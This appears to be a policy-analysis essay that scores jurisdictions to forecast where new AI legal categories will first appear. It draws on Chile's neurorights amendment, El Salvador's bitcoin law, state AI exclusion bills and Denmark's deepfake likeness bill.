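Congress can decide which AI categories the American states keep, but new ones can start almost anywhere, and the likely place depends on the kind of category. Strict rules for companies tend to come from places with large markets, and new company forms tend to come from small places that want business. DellaVigna and Kim found that size and wealth are poor predictors on their own, so a forecast has to consider who wants a particular law and who could stop it.

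### Four questions

For each place and category, the method asks four questions and gives up to two points for each answer.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who demands it locally? | An organised group or a legislator asks for this category | People complain about the problem but want another solution | Nobody |
| How few actors can block it? | One party or coalition controls every step | One other body must agree | Several must agree |
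| What does the place gain by being first? | Business, revenue or the end of a costly dispute | Reputation | Nothing obvious |
| Is there a close precedent? | Yes, in its own law | Only in foreign law | No |

In August 1998 the Netherlands would have scored seven out of eight for opening marriage to same-sex couples. Couples and the lower house wanted it, a single coalition could pass it, and registered partnership was a close precedent. The gain was mainly in reputation. The score only ranks candidates. Turning it into a probability requires a base rate, because most bills fail even in promising places.

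### Likely pioneers

Rules that protect people from AI usually cost companies money, so the first jurisdiction to adopt one has to withstand their opposition. California, New York and the EU can do so because few companies would give up those markets, but Colorado was too small. Laws that protect children meet less resistance, and many kinds of state are willing to pass them. New York and California passed the first companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and 14 states enacted similar ones in the first half of 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of those states and Democrats in six.

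Rules on frontier models have spread more slowly. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists six states whose legislators introduced bills on catastrophic risks. Of those six, only Illinois has enacted one. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection.

Small jurisdictions and those far from the centres of the AI industry have the most to gain from being the first to create new company forms and other laws meant to attract business. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which affirms a right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it was the first such act in the United States.

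Recognition of moral standing has usually depended on people who could make a claim within the political system. Whanganui iwi negotiated with the Crown over a treaty, and indigenous members sat in Ecuador's constituent assembly. No comparable group has a grievance that legal standing for AI would settle. Countries that already protect non-humans in unusual ways are the most likely to act first, but without such a group they are much less likely to act for AI than they were for animals or nature.

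Prohibitions are easiest to pass when nobody yet depends on what they forbid. A legislature controlled by one party can pass one quickly using another state's text. Republican-led states are the obvious candidates for more exclusion laws.

### Chile's protection of brain activity

Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment was not used to develop the method, so it can serve as a test. The amendment made Chile the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. According to Directorio Legislativo's *The Senate moves forward with a novel regulation on the privacy* (2021), it requires technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. It also calls for legislation on how technology may be used on people, with special attention to brain activity and the information derived from it. A separate bill proposed five "neuro-rights", including mental privacy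 and free will.

A single office, the Senate's Commission of the Future, led by Senator Guido Girardi, coordinated the effort (Neurorights Foundation's *NeuroRights in Chile*). In early 2021 Chile would have scored two points for this demand, two for precedent because its constitution already protected psychological integrity, and one for reputation. It would have scored zero on blocking, because an amendment needed large majorities in both chambers and no party had them. Its total of five would not have made Chile stand out.

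Both chambers then approved the amendment unanimously. The method counted everyone who could block the amendment, but hardly any of them had a reason to. The method should count only those likely to object, but they are harder to identify in advance.

The amendment has had practical effects. Spichak reports that in August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the American company Emotiv to erase the brain data it had collected from Girardi, by then a former senator. The court held that storing and selling the data violated his psychic integrity and privacy, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*.

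Legislators in Mexico and Brazil proposed similar protections, and those in Uruguay considered them, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. California, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut instead added neural data to the sensitive data covered by their consumer privacy laws, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026). The Neurorights Foundation supported Chile's amendment and also recommends an approach to American states, so the states may have been responding to the foundation's campaign rather than to Chile.

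### El Salvador's bitcoin law

In June 2021 El Salvador became the first country to pass a law making bitcoin legal tender, which people can use to settle debts. The law also required businesses to accept it. According to Central Banking's *IMF warns El Salvador on crypto*, the legislature voted on 8 June, three days after President Nayib Bukele announced the plan. It approved the law in three hours (Phenomenal World, 2025).

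A month earlier, El Salvador would have scored six. Bukele's party had just taken control of the legislature, the government wanted investment, and in 2001 the country had adopted the US dollar, a currency it didn't issue. It would have scored zero for demand, because no sizeable group was publicly asking for the law. The Marshall Islands would have scored at least as well, since it also uses the dollar and had passed a law in 2018 to issue its own digital currency as legal tender. The method would have put El Salvador on a shortlist, but probably not at the top.

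The method also did not account for whether the law would last. The International Monetary Fund urged El Salvador to remove bitcoin's legal-tender status in January 2022, and later made changes to the law a condition of a $1.4 billion loan. On 29 January 2025, legislators voted 55 to 2 to make acceptance voluntary (Digital Watch's *El Salvador removes Bitcoin mandate*). Salvadorans can no longer pay taxes in bitcoin.

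Reports conflict on whether bitcoin is still legal tender in El Salvador. heise online's *El Salvador abolishes Bitcoin as a currency again* reports that parliament revoked that status. ForkLog quotes a ruling-party deputy who said the reform would ensure "the permanence of bitcoin as legal tender". Businesses can now refuse bitcoin and the state won't accept it for taxes, so little remains of the original legal category.

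The Central African Republic was the only country to follow El Salvador in making bitcoin legal tender. It did so in April 2022 and reversed the decision the following year. In El Salvador, the IMF had enough influence to undo much of the law. A forecast should therefore treat whether a law is enacted and whether it survives as separate questions.

### False alarms and hindsight

A further weakness is that states with similar scores can have different outcomes. In 2026 Missouri and Oklahoma, which were both considering exclusion bills, would have scored about the same as Tennessee, because all three had willing sponsors, Republican control and other states' laws to copy. Only Tennessee enacted its bill. Missouri's died in committee, which Ungovr (2026) attributes to pressure from the Trump administration and concern that state AI rules could cost Missouri nearly $900 million in federal broadband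 money. Oklahoma's passed the House and cleared a Senate committee, but the last action that PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists is its placement on the Senate's general order on 21 April.

Hindsight can also make the method look better than it is. The four questions and both tests come from places that acted. Someone who knows the outcome can find a legal precedent in almost any country and describe almost any sponsor as evidence of local demand. A fair test would score every plausible candidate before any of them acted and count the high scorers that did nothing. If the blocking question is changed to fit Chile, Chile cannot be used to test the revised method.

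### How often do states pass exclusion laws?

Base rates are harder to adjust after the event. Four states enacted exclusion laws in the five years from 2022 to 2026, or 0.8 a year. If adoptions happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − e^(−0.8) = 1 − 0.449 = 0.551

or about 55%. The count has to be up to date. In late June 2026 The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, although FastDemocracy records that it became law in April. With only three laws, the rate would have been 0.6 a year and the chance 45%.

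Four laws are too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.0 a year, which puts the chance of another law between 20% and 87%. Starting the count in the year of the first law also inflates the rate. Three more states enacted a law between 31 March 2022, when Idaho's governor signed the first, and early December 2026. That is 0.64 laws a year, which gives a 47% chance.

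The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because legislators are introducing many more AI bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 figure above 1,500. The number of AI laws enacted grew more slowly, from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025, so the share of bills that passed fell from 16% to 12%. According to Babwah Brennen, states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Adoptions also aren't independent, because states copy each other's bills and federal pressure can discourage many states at once.

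Counting bills gives another estimate. The Regulatory Review mentions six states with exclusion bills in progress in 2026, and only Tennessee is known to have enacted one. If five states try in 2027 and each has a one-in-six chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/6)^5, or about 60%. Ohio's bill was still active in mid-2026, but it and the other unfinished bills lapse at the end of the year. A 60% chance that at least one more state enacts an exclusion law by 31 December 2027 seems reasonable.

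### Five forecasts

The percentages below are judgements based on pending bills, precedents and past failures. A law counts only once it is in force. The last column gives the chance that, once one jurisdiction has created a category, at least two others will put it into law within three years, whether by copying or independently.

| Category and deadline | What would count | Likeliest pioneers | First adoption | Two followers |
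|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in one's own likeness, 30 June 2027 | Denmark's copyright act gives everyone a right against realistic digital imitations | Denmark | 90% | 50% |
| Registered identity for AI agents, 31 December 2029 | A law requires agents to carry an identifier from a public register that names who answers for them | China, Singapore | 35% | 60% |
| Power to block risky training, 31 December 2028 | A statute lets officials stop a training run because the model may endanger the public | United States, EU | 25% | 30% |
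| Company with no responsible human, 31 December 2028 | A statute expressly lets a company operate with no human answerable for it | Argentina, a small financial centre | 8% | 35% |
| Protection of AI welfare, 31 December 2029 | A national or state statute imposes duties on people for an AI system's own sake | Britain, Switzerland | 4% | 15% |

The chance that a category both appears and spreads is the product of the last two columns. For agent identity, it is 0.35 × 0.60, or 21%.

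### Denmark's likeness bill

In June 2025 nine Danish parties, including the three then in government, agreed to change the copyright act to deal with deepfakes, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. The resulting draft would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Performers would gain a similar right over imitations of their performances. People could then use the EU's existing procedures to report such imitations to online platforms as illegal content.

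Satire and parody would normally remain legal, but IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes an exception for misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, points out that Denmark's general right against digital imitations isn't copyright in the strict sense. Copyright protects original creative works, and usually belongs to the photographer rather than the person in the photograph. The Danish authorities accept this, and appear to be using the copyright act to strengthen existing personality rights. Tennessee already lets people sue over unauthorised uses of their voice or likeness, so Denmark would be first only in putting a general right against digital imitations in copyright law.

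The Danish draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. In February the European Commission objected to parts of it, including how long performers are protected after death and the rules on platforms' liability (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026)). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Her party signed the 2025 agreement while outside the government, so the plan has survived a change of government. That broad support justifies the 90% estimate, and the June deadline allows for another delay.

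Other European governments seem to support Denmark's aim of protecting people against digital replicas more than its use of copyright law to do so. Ministers from every EU country except Hungary signed a declaration supporting such protection, and Denmark's culture minister said that Ireland intended to follow the Danish rules. The Netherlands has its own deepfake bill. A question in the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025) mentioned that bill alongside a law professor's criticism of the copyright approach. But Karttunen reports that several countries thought the problem extended beyond copyright, and France and Italy have used criminal law. The 50% estimate for followers includes countries that create a similar civil right in another statute. The chance that two put it in their copyright acts is closer to 20%.

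### Agents and dangerous training

A registered identity would link an AI agent to the person or company responsible for it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* discusses legal identity as an alternative to company-style personality. Banks, online shops and police have reasons to want to know whose agent they are dealing with. China is the most likely to create this category first because it already requires some providers to file their algorithms with the state, and a single party controls its legislature. Singapore's government also faces few obstacles and could attract companies that want a trusted register. This estimate is based on precedents rather than a particular bill, so it is less certain than the one for Denmark. Other countries would probably follow, because an agent's identifier becomes more useful as more countries recognise it.

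Governments already have some power over finished models. The Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds, according to Babwah Brennen, even though it opposes state regulation of such models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict general-purpose models or withdraw them from the market.

Tennessee has gone further by regulating what companies may train AI to do. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports that the state enacted SB 1493, which makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. The text from the Tennessee General Assembly (2026) lets a court order a company to retrain an AI system and to stop operating it until the company has corrected the violation. But the law targets particular uses and doesn't let officials stop a training run because the model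 might become dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous work, comes closer. Its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. The EU could amend the AI Act instead, but it is still struggling to apply the current version. Other countries are less likely to follow than they are on agent identity, because few of them host the largest training runs. American states could also move in the opposite direction by copying Montana's right to compute.

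### Companies without people, and AI welfare

Argentina came closest to allowing a company with no responsible human, but its government retreated in August 2026. It has perhaps an even chance of creating automated companies in some form by the end of 2027, but a version with a responsible person would not meet the criterion. A small financial centre could still allow companies with no responsible human, though foreign banks might refuse to serve them. If one jurisdiction attracted business this way, its rivals could copy the statute within months. Ohio's exclusion bill would do the opposite and bar AI systems from management roles (LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025)).

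A law protecting AI welfare would not have to make AI a legal person. Cruelty laws protect animals, which cannot own property or sue, and even Utah could pass a similar law for AI without repealing its exclusion law. But there is no local demand for such a law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review, but it can change how it treats its models without legislation. If evidence of AI sentience became much stronger, Britain could extend the approach it took with its animal sentience committee, and Switzerland could extend its constitution's recognition of the dignity of living beings. Without such evidence, a government that acted first would gain little and would invite the objection that it was protecting software before people.
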